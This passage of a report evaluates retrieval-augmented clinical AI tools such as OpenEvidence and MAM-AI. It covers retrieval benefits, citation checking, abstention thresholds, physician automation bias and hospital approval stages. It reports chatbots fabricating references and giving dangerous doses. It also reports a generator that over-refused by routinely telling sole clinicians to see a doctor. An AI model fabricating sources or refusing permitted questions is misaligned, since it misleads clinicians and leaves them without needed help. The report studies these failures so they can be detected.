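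The choice of questions can't explain the whole disagreement, because OpenEvidence also led on a sample from HealthBench (+14.1 for accuracy). The difference in scoring may explain more. HealthBench normally checks answers against criteria that physicians wrote in advance, whereas these physicians chose the answer they preferred. Their preferences can reflect qualities that the criteria omit, such as whether the answer suits a specialist. Physicians can also prefer a convincing answer that contains an error, and the median physician took only about two minutes to submit a comparison.

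Neither study tested whether retrieval improves the answers. The products use different generators and instructions as well as different sources, and nobody switched off OpenEvidence's search to see how its answers changed. The results can still help a hospital choose between products, but the hospital should run its own questions through each one.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the models that generated the answers differed in strength. In Kim and colleagues' tests, stronger models generally benefited less from retrieval. Ren found the same pattern on HealthBench, where retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion.

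But whether retrieval helps depends less on a model's general strength than on whether it can already answer the question. Exam questions and published cases mostly test established knowledge, which a strong model has learned from many sources. The wording and grade of a particular German recommendation are harder to reproduce without retrieval, which is probably why GPT-5 did better with retrieval on the additional mouth cancer questions while GPT-5.4 did worse with it on exams. In the neurology study, GPT-4o without retrieval did worse on newer guidelines, including one from 2024 that its training data probably lacked. Models are least able to answer questions about local protocols and patients' records without retrieval, because general training doesn't include details such as which drug a hospital stocks.

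How well the collection fits the questions also matters. Masanneck and colleagues and Vollmer and colleagues searched the guidelines that the questions came from, while Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of passages on every subject. When Ren tested MAM-AI's maternal health collection on 23,241 multiple-choice questions, many of them about broader medicine, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 51.9%. Kim and colleagues found that, on the JAMA cases, the same repaired system lowered accuracy when it searched Wikipedia alone or medical reference works alone, but raised it for both models when it searched the full collection.

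Tests of retrieval can give different results even on closely related tasks. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models descriptions of epileptic seizures and asked where in the brain the seizures had started. Adding similar solved cases to the prompt and shuffling the answer options improved six models' scores, but a paired test clearly supported the gain for only one. Yuan and colleagues also describe an earlier study of antibiotics for preventing heart infections, in which retrieval lowered the accuracy of two models and barely changed that of a third.

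Much of the evidence is already old for this field. The neurology study and the study with 80,482 judgments used models from 2024. The newest model that Kim and colleagues tested with and without retrieval was GPT-5.4, and the newest in the product comparisons were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. None of these studies includes the stronger models released in the second half of 2026.

The trend suggests that retrieval will add less to those models on established medical knowledge. The losses seem less likely to disappear, since GPT-5.5 changed most of its correct answers after being given a single outdated document in Ahmed and colleagues' test.

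### Running the comparison in a hospital

A hospital can check whether retrieval improves its own system's answers by running the same test three ways. The generator answers first without retrieval, then with the live search, and finally with the correct passages supplied by a clinician, as Vollmer and colleagues did with DeepSeek. The difference between the first two results is the net effect of retrieval, and the difference between the last two is how much a perfect search could still add.

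The results should be paired, question by question. Suppose a hospital asks 200 questions and gets these invented results.

| | Correct with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without retrieval | 130 | 12 |
| Wrong without retrieval | 30 | 28 |

Retrieval corrects 30 answers and spoils 12, so accuracy rises from 142 of 200 (71%) to 160 of 200 (80%). McNemar's test, which Yuan and colleagues used on their seizure results, checks whether this gain is more than luck by comparing only the 42 answers that changed. If retrieval made no real difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100 tries. A clinician should then read the 12 spoiled answers, starting with any that involve a dose or a contraindication.

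The collection a system searches must not contain answered copies of the test questions. Yuan and colleagues' collection contained repeated descriptions of the same seizures, so a search could return a test question along with its answer. A simple program that copied the most similar case scored 55.7 out of 100, but only 50.4 when the researchers kept identical descriptions from appearing in both the collection and the test. A hospital that writes test questions from old cases should first remove those cases from the collection.

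It also helps to report the results separately for general medical knowledge, recent guidelines, local protocols and patients' records. Without retrieval, a model will get almost every question about a local protocol wrong, so the gains on a few such questions can raise the average even when retrieval makes the answers to all the others worse. If that happens, the developer can limit retrieval to the questions that need it, although Kim and colleagues caution that it is difficult to predict which ones will benefit. They recommend repeating the comparison whenever the generator, retriever, collection or intended use changes. This is especially worthwhile after an upgrade to a stronger generator, because passages that helped the old model may make the new one's answers worse.

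## Checking citations and deciding when not to answer

A hospital can estimate how often its system is right by testing it on 200 questions, but this doesn't establish whether a particular answer is right. To judge the answer on her screen, a physician has to rely on its citations. A cited source may not exist, may not support the sentence it is attached to, may describe a different kind of patient, or may be weak evidence.

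People often treat these problems as one. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, a framework for checking manuscripts before publication, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) separate fabricated citations from "contextually unsupported" ones. They warn that either kind can distort risk estimates and clinical recommendations. At the bedside, it helps to ask all four questions separately because each needs a different check.

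### One answer, sentence by sentence

Suppose the physician treating the woman with the weak leg receives a five-sentence answer with a citation in each sentence. Both the answer and the trial in its fourth sentence are invented.

| Sentence | Cited source | Exists? | Supports the sentence? | Applies to her? | Good evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guideline advises against thrombolysis for mild, non-disabling deficits. | 2026 guideline | Yes | Yes | No | |
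| If you treat, give tenecteplase at 0.4 mg per kilogram. | 2026 guideline | Yes | No | | |
| Patients who had recently taken a DOAC did not bleed more after thrombolysis. | Observational study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| A randomized trial in patients taking apixaban confirmed this. | Invented trial | No | | | |
| Measure blood glucose before treatment. | 2026 guideline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

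The error in the fourth sentence is the easiest to catch, since a search for the trial's title finds nothing. The physician has to open the guideline to catch the error in the second sentence, because the guideline recommends 0.25 mg per kilogram and advises against 0.4.

The first sentence is more dangerous because opening the source seems to confirm it. The recommendation is real and the answer reports it accurately, but this patient can't walk, so her deficit is disabling. Only someone who compares the recommendation with the patient will notice the mismatch.

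Checking the third sentence requires some knowledge of research methods. In an observational study, physicians decide whom to treat, and they may have chosen the DOAC patients who seemed least likely to bleed. The guideline still describes the safety of thrombolysis in such patients as unknown.

The answer also never mentions that apixaban within 48 hours is a relative contraindication. No check of the five citations would reveal this.

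### Sources that do not exist

A language model that writes a reference from memory assembles it from likely parts, so a false reference can look real. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested chatbots on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. GPT fabricated 27% of its references and Grok fabricated 50%. Many of the fabricated references had plausible authors, recognizable journals and consistent page numbers, and readers could identify them only by searching several databases.

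Three other papers checked references on surgical subjects. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used 70 recommendations from orthopedic guidelines, and *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* examined a single output on broken bones that pierce the skin. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* covered surgery for a birth defect of the urethra.

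| Subject | Tool | References | No matching publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopedic guidelines | ChatGPT-5 | 2,736 | 195 (7%) |
| Open fractures | ChatGPT-5.3 | 45 | 15 (33%) |
| Hypospadias | ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 (15%) |
| Hypospadias | DeepSeek | 39 | 13 (33%) |
| Hypospadias | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 0 |
| Hypospadias | OpenEvidence | 47 | 0 |

Gemini's zero fabricated references are less impressive than OpenEvidence's, because 34 of Gemini's 40 references only mentioned a guideline in general terms, which gives a physician nothing to look up. All 47 of OpenEvidence's references were verifiable. In a much larger check, Lotan and colleagues also found no confirmed fabrication by OpenEvidence, although three abstracts had attribution errors.

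Retrieval makes this problem fairly easy to solve, as long as the software rather than the generator writes the reference. In MAM-AI, the offline app for nurse-midwives, every stored passage has a header with its source, page number and an identifier calculated from its text. A program can compare each label in an answer with the passages the system retrieved, remove any label that doesn't match, and print the reference from the stored record.

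References that a model wrote from memory are harder to check. ChatGPT-5 gave the wrong PubMed number for 37% of its orthopedic references, although only 7% were fabricated. A checking program should therefore search by title and author as well as by number, because rejecting every reference with a wrong number would discard many real papers.

### Real sources that do not support the answer

Confirming that a source exists is only weak evidence that the answer reports it correctly. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found that OpenEvidence avoided fabricated citations but made errors of interpretation even when its citations were accurate.

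Jessica Bergsbaken, Paije Wilson and three colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison documented two such errors in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* in 2026. They reviewed the literature on OpenEvidence and asked it specific questions about drug treatment. According to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and, when asked about managing a miscarriage, summarized research that did not apply to the question.

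The miscarriage error belongs under the third question, because research can be genuine and correctly summarized but still concern the wrong situation. The dose error is harder to classify because a generator can misread a correct source, combine two regimens or repeat a mistake in the source, and each problem needs a different fix. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin health librarians, highlights that the study examined how the tool summarizes its sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked.

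A hospital can't estimate from two errors how often such errors occur. But the tool has supported more than 200 million clinical consultations, according to Pharmacy Times (2026), so even a rare error could reach many patients. Bergsbaken advises using such tools alongside other resources. For a dose, that means a drug reference that doesn't depend on the same system.

Measurements of support are harder to compare than counts of fabricated references, because researchers define support differently. In the study by Kim and colleagues, experts judged fewer than half of the retrieved passages cited by GPT-4o and Llama to be relevant. They counted a passage as relevant if it contained a fact needed for the answer, but a passage without such a fact can still support the minor point for which the model cited it.

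Physicians and scientists also misreport their sources. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* pooled studies that checked statements in medical papers against the works they cited. The error rate was 21.5% in one group of studies and 12.7% in another, for which the reviewers had to estimate the number of statements checked. The rates for major errors alone were 10.5% and 6.1%. A hospital can't reasonably demand that a system never misreport a source, but an emergency physician has only minutes to correct a mistake, rather than the months available to a journal article's author.

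### Sources about a different patient

One of the dangerous answers in Ren's tests of Gemma 3n, the generator rejected for MAM-AI, concerned a two-week-old baby with jaundice and an infected umbilical cord. The model suggested ceftriaxone, an antibiotic commonly used for severe infections. In a jaundiced newborn, the drug can displace bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, from its carrier in the blood and lead to brain damage. A citation to a general guideline on severe infection would have been real and accurate, but it would not have made the answer safe for this baby.

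Software can make such mismatches easier to spot by printing the patient population beside each citation. For the woman with the weak leg, the physician would see at once from the label "patients with non-disabling deficits" that the first citation doesn't fit. The system can also list the patient details it used, such as age, pregnancy, kidney function and current drugs. If the list omits apixaban, the physician knows the answer didn't take it into account.

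### Grading the evidence

In July 2026, OpenEvidence addressed the fourth question with EvidenceGrade, a feature that rates the certainty of the literature an answer cites and shows the physician the rating. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, reports that the feature adapts GRADE, the method used for World Health Organization guidelines and Cochrane reviews. The company says it wants to stop small observational studies from carrying the same weight as randomized, blinded trials.

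In ordinary GRADE, a panel rates all the evidence on a question together as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start high and observational studies start low. The panel then lowers the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results or too few patients, and can sometimes raise it, such as when an effect is very large. EvidenceGrade automates this work and extends it to questions that no panel has reviewed, which are most of the questions physicians ask.

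In the invented answer, a rating like this could help readers judge the third sentence by showing that the evidence on DOACs is observational. It would not reveal that the 0.4 mg dose is misreported, and might make the dose more convincing because the guideline cited is a strong source. GRADE lowers a rating when the patients studied differ from those in the question, so it partly covers whether the evidence fits the patient. But a panel makes that judgment for a group of patients, and someone still has to make it for this one. A buyer should ask the company how often its automatic ratings match those of expert panels, particularly where the panels rated the evidence as weak.

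A rating displayed after the answer also cannot change what the generator received. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, a commentary on medical retrieval, proposes ranking passages partly by study design, sample size and source credibility. This could keep a small study from crowding out a large trial, but it could also hide the only evidence on a rare disease. A developer would therefore want to test the ranking on rare-disease questions first.

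### Checking support automatically

A physician can check five sentences by hand, but a hospital monitoring thousands of answers needs software. A support checker splits each answer into claims that each state one fact. A language model then compares each claim with the cited passage and labels it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

Suppose an answer tells the physician to give tenecteplase at 0.25 mg per kilogram, up to 40 mg, within 4.5 hours. The cited passage gives the same dose per kilogram, but its maximum is 25 mg and it includes no time limit.

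| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The dose is 0.25 mg per kilogram. | Supported |
| The maximum is 40 mg. | Contradicted |
| The time limit is 4.5 hours. | Not mentioned |

The usual faithfulness score is the share of claims that the passage supports, here 1/3. It weights all claims equally, so an answer with 19 supported, harmless facts and one unsupported, deadly dose would score 0.95. In clinical use, a sentence should be withheld if the passage contradicts a dose or contraindication in it, whatever the overall score. Splitting an answer into claims can also cause errors. "Consider thrombolysis if clotting tests are normal" must be kept whole, because removing the condition changes the advice.

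Ren measured faithfulness more simply, by judging whole answers. Three generators answered 2,989 questions using the most relevant guideline passages available, so poor retrieval couldn't cause the errors. Lynx, a model built to detect hallucinations, passed or failed each answer, and GPT-5 then sorted the failures by cause. The last column counts only contradictions and unsupported additions, as a share of all answers.

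| Generator and prompt | Contradiction | Unsupported addition | Omission | Refusal | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 51 | 28 | 63 | 27 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4, new | 44 | 55 | 26 | 7 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3n, original | 91 | 96 | 47 | 14 | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3n, new | 88 | 105 | 30 | 103 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, original | 16 | 59 | 9 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, new | 21 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 3.7% |

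Lynx raised many false alarms. Ren reports that only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, although the counts in the table imply a higher share for most combinations. Sixteen of the flagged failures were caused by guideline passages that contradicted one another, not by the generator. gpt-oss-120b, which had been the best grader of MAM-AI's answers, failed at this task because it labeled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. A hospital therefore has to validate a grader separately for each task.

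The detector also missed errors. To estimate how many, Ren had GPT-5 reread 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed for each combination, then extrapolated the result to the rest. The estimated share of unfaithful answers rose to between 19% and 96%. The 96% estimate was for Qwen with a third, more detailed prompt, which had the lowest rate by the main measure, at 0.97%.

Ren sets the higher estimates aside because they mostly reflect the length of the answers. Long answers contain sound medical information that isn't in the three passages, and a strict judge counts all of it as unsupported. That is a fair reason not to call Qwen unreliable. But a physician who checks a citation for a true statement and finds nothing about it has still wasted her time, and she can't tell that statement from a false one. A vendor that reports a faithfulness rate should therefore explain whether it counts true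 statements missing from the passages as failures.

Masimov and colleagues estimated missed errors more directly in a test on European heart guidelines. Their checker missed between a fifth and almost a third of the confirmed errors, depending on how narrowly the researchers limited its search.

Automatic checking is also spreading to summaries of patients' records. UW Health's *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (November 2026) announced a free grading tool, available through the record-software company Epic, to replace some of the work of comparing each summary with the full chart.

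### Why omissions escape

A support checker tests only the claims in an answer, so it can't detect omissions. If an answer gives the correct dose of tenecteplase but leaves out the apixaban warning, every claim in it can pass, even though the answer could lead a physician to cause a hemorrhage. Ren reasonably excluded omissions from the faithfulness rate because leaving out information is not the same as inventing it.

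To find omissions, a reviewer has to check the answer against a list of statements it must contain. Such lists exist for test questions but not for the questions physicians ask in practice. For a few high-risk subjects, a hospital can write a standing checklist. Every answer about thrombolysis, for example, might have to address the time of onset, blood glucose and anticoagulants. If one is missing, the system can search again for that item or show the physician that the answer doesn't cover it.

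### When the system should not answer

When the system can't find enough support for any answer, the safe response is to abstain. The guideline may not cover the subject, or two current sources may disagree. If the sources are adequate but a fact about the patient is missing, such as when she last took apixaban, the system should ask for it.

A system can decline to answer one part of a question and still answer the rest. For the woman with the weak leg, it could report that her deficit counts as disabling and give the drug dose, then state that its sources don't settle whether to treat her when she has recently taken apixaban. It could also list the blood tests and kidney results that would help her physician decide.

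### Similarity scores as a gate

Deciding when to abstain takes the least computation if the system reuses the cosine similarity it has already calculated for each passage. It discards any passage that scores below a cutoff, and if none are left, it abstains or answers without retrieval.

Ren tested this idea on 6,228 pairs of Kenyan questions and retrieved passages, which a language model had rated for relevance. Ren used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen relevant passage scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. For example, if two relevant passages score 0.62 and 0.54, and three irrelevant ones score 0.58, 0.51 and 0.49, the relevant passage scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

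The similarity score reached an AUC of 0.72 at best. A rule based on how far the top passage stood out from the others did much worse, at 0.57. Ren wanted about 0.80, a common rule of thumb for a usable cutoff. An AUC of 0.80 wouldn't guarantee safety, since even a good score lets through many bad passages when useful ones are rare.

Only about 20% of the passages in this test met Ren's strict standard of complete and specific content. The next table converts the published rates into approximate numbers for 1,000 passages, about 200 of which would meet that standard.

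| Cutoff | Passages kept | Useful passages kept | Other passages kept | Useful passages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 700 | 180 | 520 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 360 | 125 | 235 | 75 |
| 0.60 | 110 | 45 | 65 | 155 |

At the loosest cutoff, most of the passages the generator receives are not useful. The strictest cutoff removes about three-quarters of the useful passages, and more than half of the passages it keeps are still not useful.

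A high score doesn't guarantee useful evidence because the embedding mostly captures the subject. For severe vomiting in pregnancy, MAM-AI retrieved a study exercise that covered the right condition but included no treatment. An outdated protocol can also score higher than the current one, as in the brain-death example.

A relevant passage may not improve the answer. On 300 questions, Ren tested whether the similarity score could predict when retrieval would help Gemma 3n and when it would hurt. The AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Using retrieval only when it helped would have raised key-fact recall from 0.297 to 0.354. Ren didn't repeat this part of the test with MAM-AI's final generator and prompt, which might behave differently.

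### Other ways to decide

A language model can judge whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question. Kim and colleagues' repaired system had such a filter, but many of the passages Llama cited were still irrelevant. The filter also judged passages one at a time, and a set of individually relevant passages can still lack a fact needed for the answer.

A more demanding version has the model list the facts it needs before it reads anything, then quote the sentence that supplies each one. In the stroke case, the list might include the last dose of apixaban. No guideline passage can supply it, so the model would have to request it. But the same model writes the list, and it can omit the drug there too.

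Ren suggests looking for signs of uncertainty in the generator's output instead, for example by asking the same question several times and abstaining when the answers differ. This can catch guesses, but not errors that come from the retrieved text, because a generator given an old brain-death protocol will repeat its 6-hour rule every time. The method also fails when a system stores its answers, as OpenEvidence probably does, because repeating the question returns the same answer.

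The support checker can also run after the answer is written and remove any sentence that fails the check. This takes more time but tests the actual text, and it is best suited to doses and contraindications. Because each method misses different errors, a hospital might use both a sufficiency check before the answer is written and a support check afterward, at least for high-risk questions.

### The cost of refusing too often

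A system can avoid giving wrong doses by refusing every question. With its original prompt, MAM-AI's generator came close to this because it so often told users to see a doctor, even though its intended users are often the only clinicians available. The new prompt roughly doubled the share of key facts in the answers, but potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. In the faithfulness test, Gemma 4's flagged refusals fell from 27 to 7 and its unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

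Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a wrong answer does harm H, a refusal costs C, and the answer has a probability p of being wrong, abstaining is better when

p × H > C, or p > C / H.

If a wrong answer about thrombolysis is 100 times as bad as making the physician look it up, the system should abstain whenever its risk of error exceeds 1%. For a question about how to store a vaccine, where a mistake might be only five times as bad as a refusal, the threshold is 20%. No system can estimate its risk of error exactly, but these examples show why a single cutoff for all questions makes little sense. The threshold should also be higher in a clinic with no specialist to call, because a refusal does more harm there.

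Harm also depends on the direction of the error. Sending a patient with a minor complaint to the emergency department wastes time and money, but telling someone with a real emergency to stay at home can be fatal. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) conclude that OpenEvidence's advice on how urgently patients need care leans toward caution. They cite an earlier benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies.

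A hospital can use questions it already has to test whether the system declines to answer when it should. The tester asks each question twice, first with the full collection and then with every passage that answers it removed. Refusals in the first run show how often the system withholds an answer it could have supported. In the second run, a clinician reads whatever the system still answers. Some of those answers will be correct because the model learned the facts in training, but any that cite a passage for a fact the passage doesn't contain should count as failures.

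## Approving the system and supervising its use

Many clinicians began using retrieval tools before their hospitals had tested any. More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally, most often to summarize research and standards of care (American Medical Association, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). In the largest study of such use, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analyzed how US clinicians use OpenEvidence. The study covered 952,008 verified clinicians, who asked about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). Monthly users rose from 355 to more than 700,000, and the average user's monthly questions rose from 18 to nearly 40.

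Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions, drug information for 14.1% and diagnosis for 13.9%. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the questions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The share of questions outside the clinician's own specialty ranged from 35% to 88% and was highest in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Physicians in their first ten years after graduation used the service about 2.5 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. The people asking are therefore often those least able to recognize a wrong answer.

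The researchers did not measure whether the answers were right or whether they changed anyone's care. Three of them work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its content to the company, as the Swiss physician Jean Gabriel Jeannot points out in *OpenEvidence* (2026). Those ties matter less for a count of questions than they would for a test of accuracy. The count is also useful for checking what the company says about its usage. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* repeats the company's claim that about 400,000 US physicians consult the service daily. Physicians made up 58.4% of the users in the *JAMA* study. If the same share held in June 2026, only about 410,000 physicians used the service at all that month, so the daily figure looks too high.

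### Whether physicians catch the errors

A hospital may accept an imperfect system because a physician reads every answer before acting on it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this safeguard with a retrieval system that displays its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first without the system. They then saw the system's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Nobody told them beforehand that some of the system's answers were wrong.

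Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The next table covers only the decisions in which the physician or the system, but not both, was right at first.

| Situation | A citation seemed to support the system | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
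| System wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when they saw no support for a wrong one. When a passage seemed to support the wrong answer, 15 of 23 gave up their own correct answer. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without proving the answer, and that the physicians didn't reliably notice the difference.

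The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so difficult questions may have produced both convincing passages and hesitant physicians. There was also no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without the system, and reconsidering alone might have improved accuracy. The test was easier than practice because the physicians had to assess every source and the software highlighted the relevant sentences for them. On a ward, a physician can skip the sources.

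Published figures on how often clinicians open citations seem to be lacking, and Nonalgorithmic lists this among the things evaluations rarely measure. A hospital can use its own logs to count the answers for which the user opened at least one source, with a separate count for answers about doses. These counts are only an upper limit on how often users check the sources, since a person can open a paper and read only the title.

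*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

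That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. The average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the group's advice was sound. If these physicians did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they averaged about 62% on the cases with flawed advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice.

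*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced participants' accuracy below their unaided level. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had first shown ten correct suggestions to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Few hospitals would keep a tool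 with that error rate, and a mammogram category is different from a cited answer, so the size of the drop may not carry over to retrieval-augmented generation.

Showing more of the system's reasoning doesn't eliminate over-reliance on wrong output. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians said which of several AI outputs they would rely on most. Over-reliance on wrong output was 27.4% with a reasoning model and 23.9% with a system that works in several steps, while distrust of correct output fell much further, from 52.9% to 4.6%. These figures measure stated intentions, but they suggest that a more persuasive design may do more to help physicians accept right answers than to help them spot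 wrong ones.

None of this justifies withholding the tools. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes, however, that an older trial with written cases found no significant benefit from GPT-4. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians corrected nearly five errors for every one they introduced.

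Physicians in real clinics may also be less suggestible than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had used the chatbot from those of physicians who hadn't, which suggests that the physicians didn't simply copy its assessments. But comparing notes can't show how physicians respond when the chatbot is wrong.

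A hospital should plan for its physicians to catch some of the system's errors and miss others. Suppose 1,000 answers include 20 dangerous ones. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who already had the right answer kept it 64.6% of the time when the system disagreed. At that rate, physicians would miss about seven of the 20, or about 13 if every one came with a convincing citation. Both estimates are optimistic for questions outside a physician's field, because she may not have an answer of her own.

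### Stages of approval

Because the physician is only a partial safeguard, the hospital needs evidence of how the system performs before she uses it and how the two perform together afterward. It can collect this evidence in stages, each exposing more people to the system than the last.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of use | Which users, questions and sources the tests have to cover | Whether the system works |
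| Test on local questions | How often answers are right, and whether retrieval improves them | Failures on questions that nobody thought to include |
| Expert review graded by harm | How serious the errors are | Dangerous errors that are rare |
| Silent trial | Performance on real questions at real volume | How clinicians react to the answers |
| Limited release | How clinicians use and check the answers | Rare harms, or most effects on patients' outcomes |
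| Monitoring | Whether performance is changing | Errors outside the sample that nobody reports |

The definition of use can fit on a page. For a stroke tool, it might list emergency physicians and the stroke team as users, cover eligibility for thrombolysis, doses and the local protocol, and exclude children, pregnant patients and the interpretation of scans. The exclusions need their own tests, because a written definition doesn't stop users from asking excluded questions.

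The definition should also name the product's functions. Besides ordinary search, OpenEvidence includes DeepConsult, which compares hundreds of studies in one run, and a tool that transcribes patient visits, according to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*. Testing the search reveals little about how well the transcription works. The company also runs advertisements from drug and device manufacturers, so a buyer should ask whether one can appear beside an answer about the drug it promotes.

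Some hospital guidance already addresses these tools, mainly to protect privacy. MaineHealth, a hospital system, tells its doctors not to enter protected health information into OpenEvidence, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which summarizes an NBC News report. Jeannot gives Swiss physicians similar advice and adds that they should check the cited sources for any answer that affects treatment, especially outside their own practice. The physician with the stroke patient could still enter the deficit, the stroke score and the time of the last apixaban dose without a name or record number, but she should leave out details that would identify a patient with an unusual history.

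Such a rule has to change once the tool can read the chart directly. In December 2026, OpenEvidence began offering US hospitals free systemwide deployment within their record software (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). A free product can bypass the purchasing process that would normally prompt a safety review, so the hospital needs to require a review whenever a tool connects to patients' records, whatever its price.

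The test on local questions includes the comparison with the no-retrieval baseline and should use the kinds of questions clinicians ask. Jeannot observes that most published evaluations concern diagnosis and licensing-style exams, although physicians ask far more often about treatment. Exam scores can also mislead. According to Boing Boing, an unpublished study found that OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45% of harder medical questions correctly, despite a perfect score on the US licensing exam.

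In the harm-graded review, two clinicians independently judge what would happen if a colleague acted on each answer. They can use a simple four-level scale: no harm, delay or inconvenience, temporary injury, and lasting injury or death. A third clinician settles disagreements. The reviewers have to grade omissions as well as false statements, and they should record whether the cited passage makes an error look convincing. A less accurate system with 12 trivial errors in 300 answers may be safer than one with two errors about anticoagulants. The hospital should set its limits before anyone sees the results, so that it is less tempted to excuse a bad result.

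A silent trial runs the system on real questions without showing anyone the answers. Physicians continue to use their normal references, and reviewers read the stored answers later. This can reveal that the system takes a minute to answer at night, or that staff write "TNK" for tenecteplase and the search finds nothing. People have little reason to type questions that bring no reply, so the hospital may need to collect questions from the on-call pharmacist or an existing search log. It also has to decide in advance what a reviewer should do if a stored answer identifies a danger the treating team missed.

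Before any release, the hospital can test its own staff with invented cases in which some of the system's answers are wrong. Chanda and colleagues recommend varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately, which would show whether misleading citations cause staff errors. Even a test with 20 physicians and ten cases would be informative for a hospital. If most of the physicians accept a wrong dose because the guideline's name appears beside it, the display needs to change before the system goes live.

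One department then starts using the system in a limited release, preferably at hours when a specialist is available to answer the same questions. Reviewers read a large share of the answers each day and ask physicians what they did with them. Comparing the department with a similar one can reveal effects on speed or on calls to specialists. Effects on survival or disability are usually too small to detect in one department over a few months.

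### What 300 safe answers prove

Dangerous answers should be rare, which makes them hard to count. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual upper limit is the value of p that would give a clean result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

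| Tests with no dangerous answer | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

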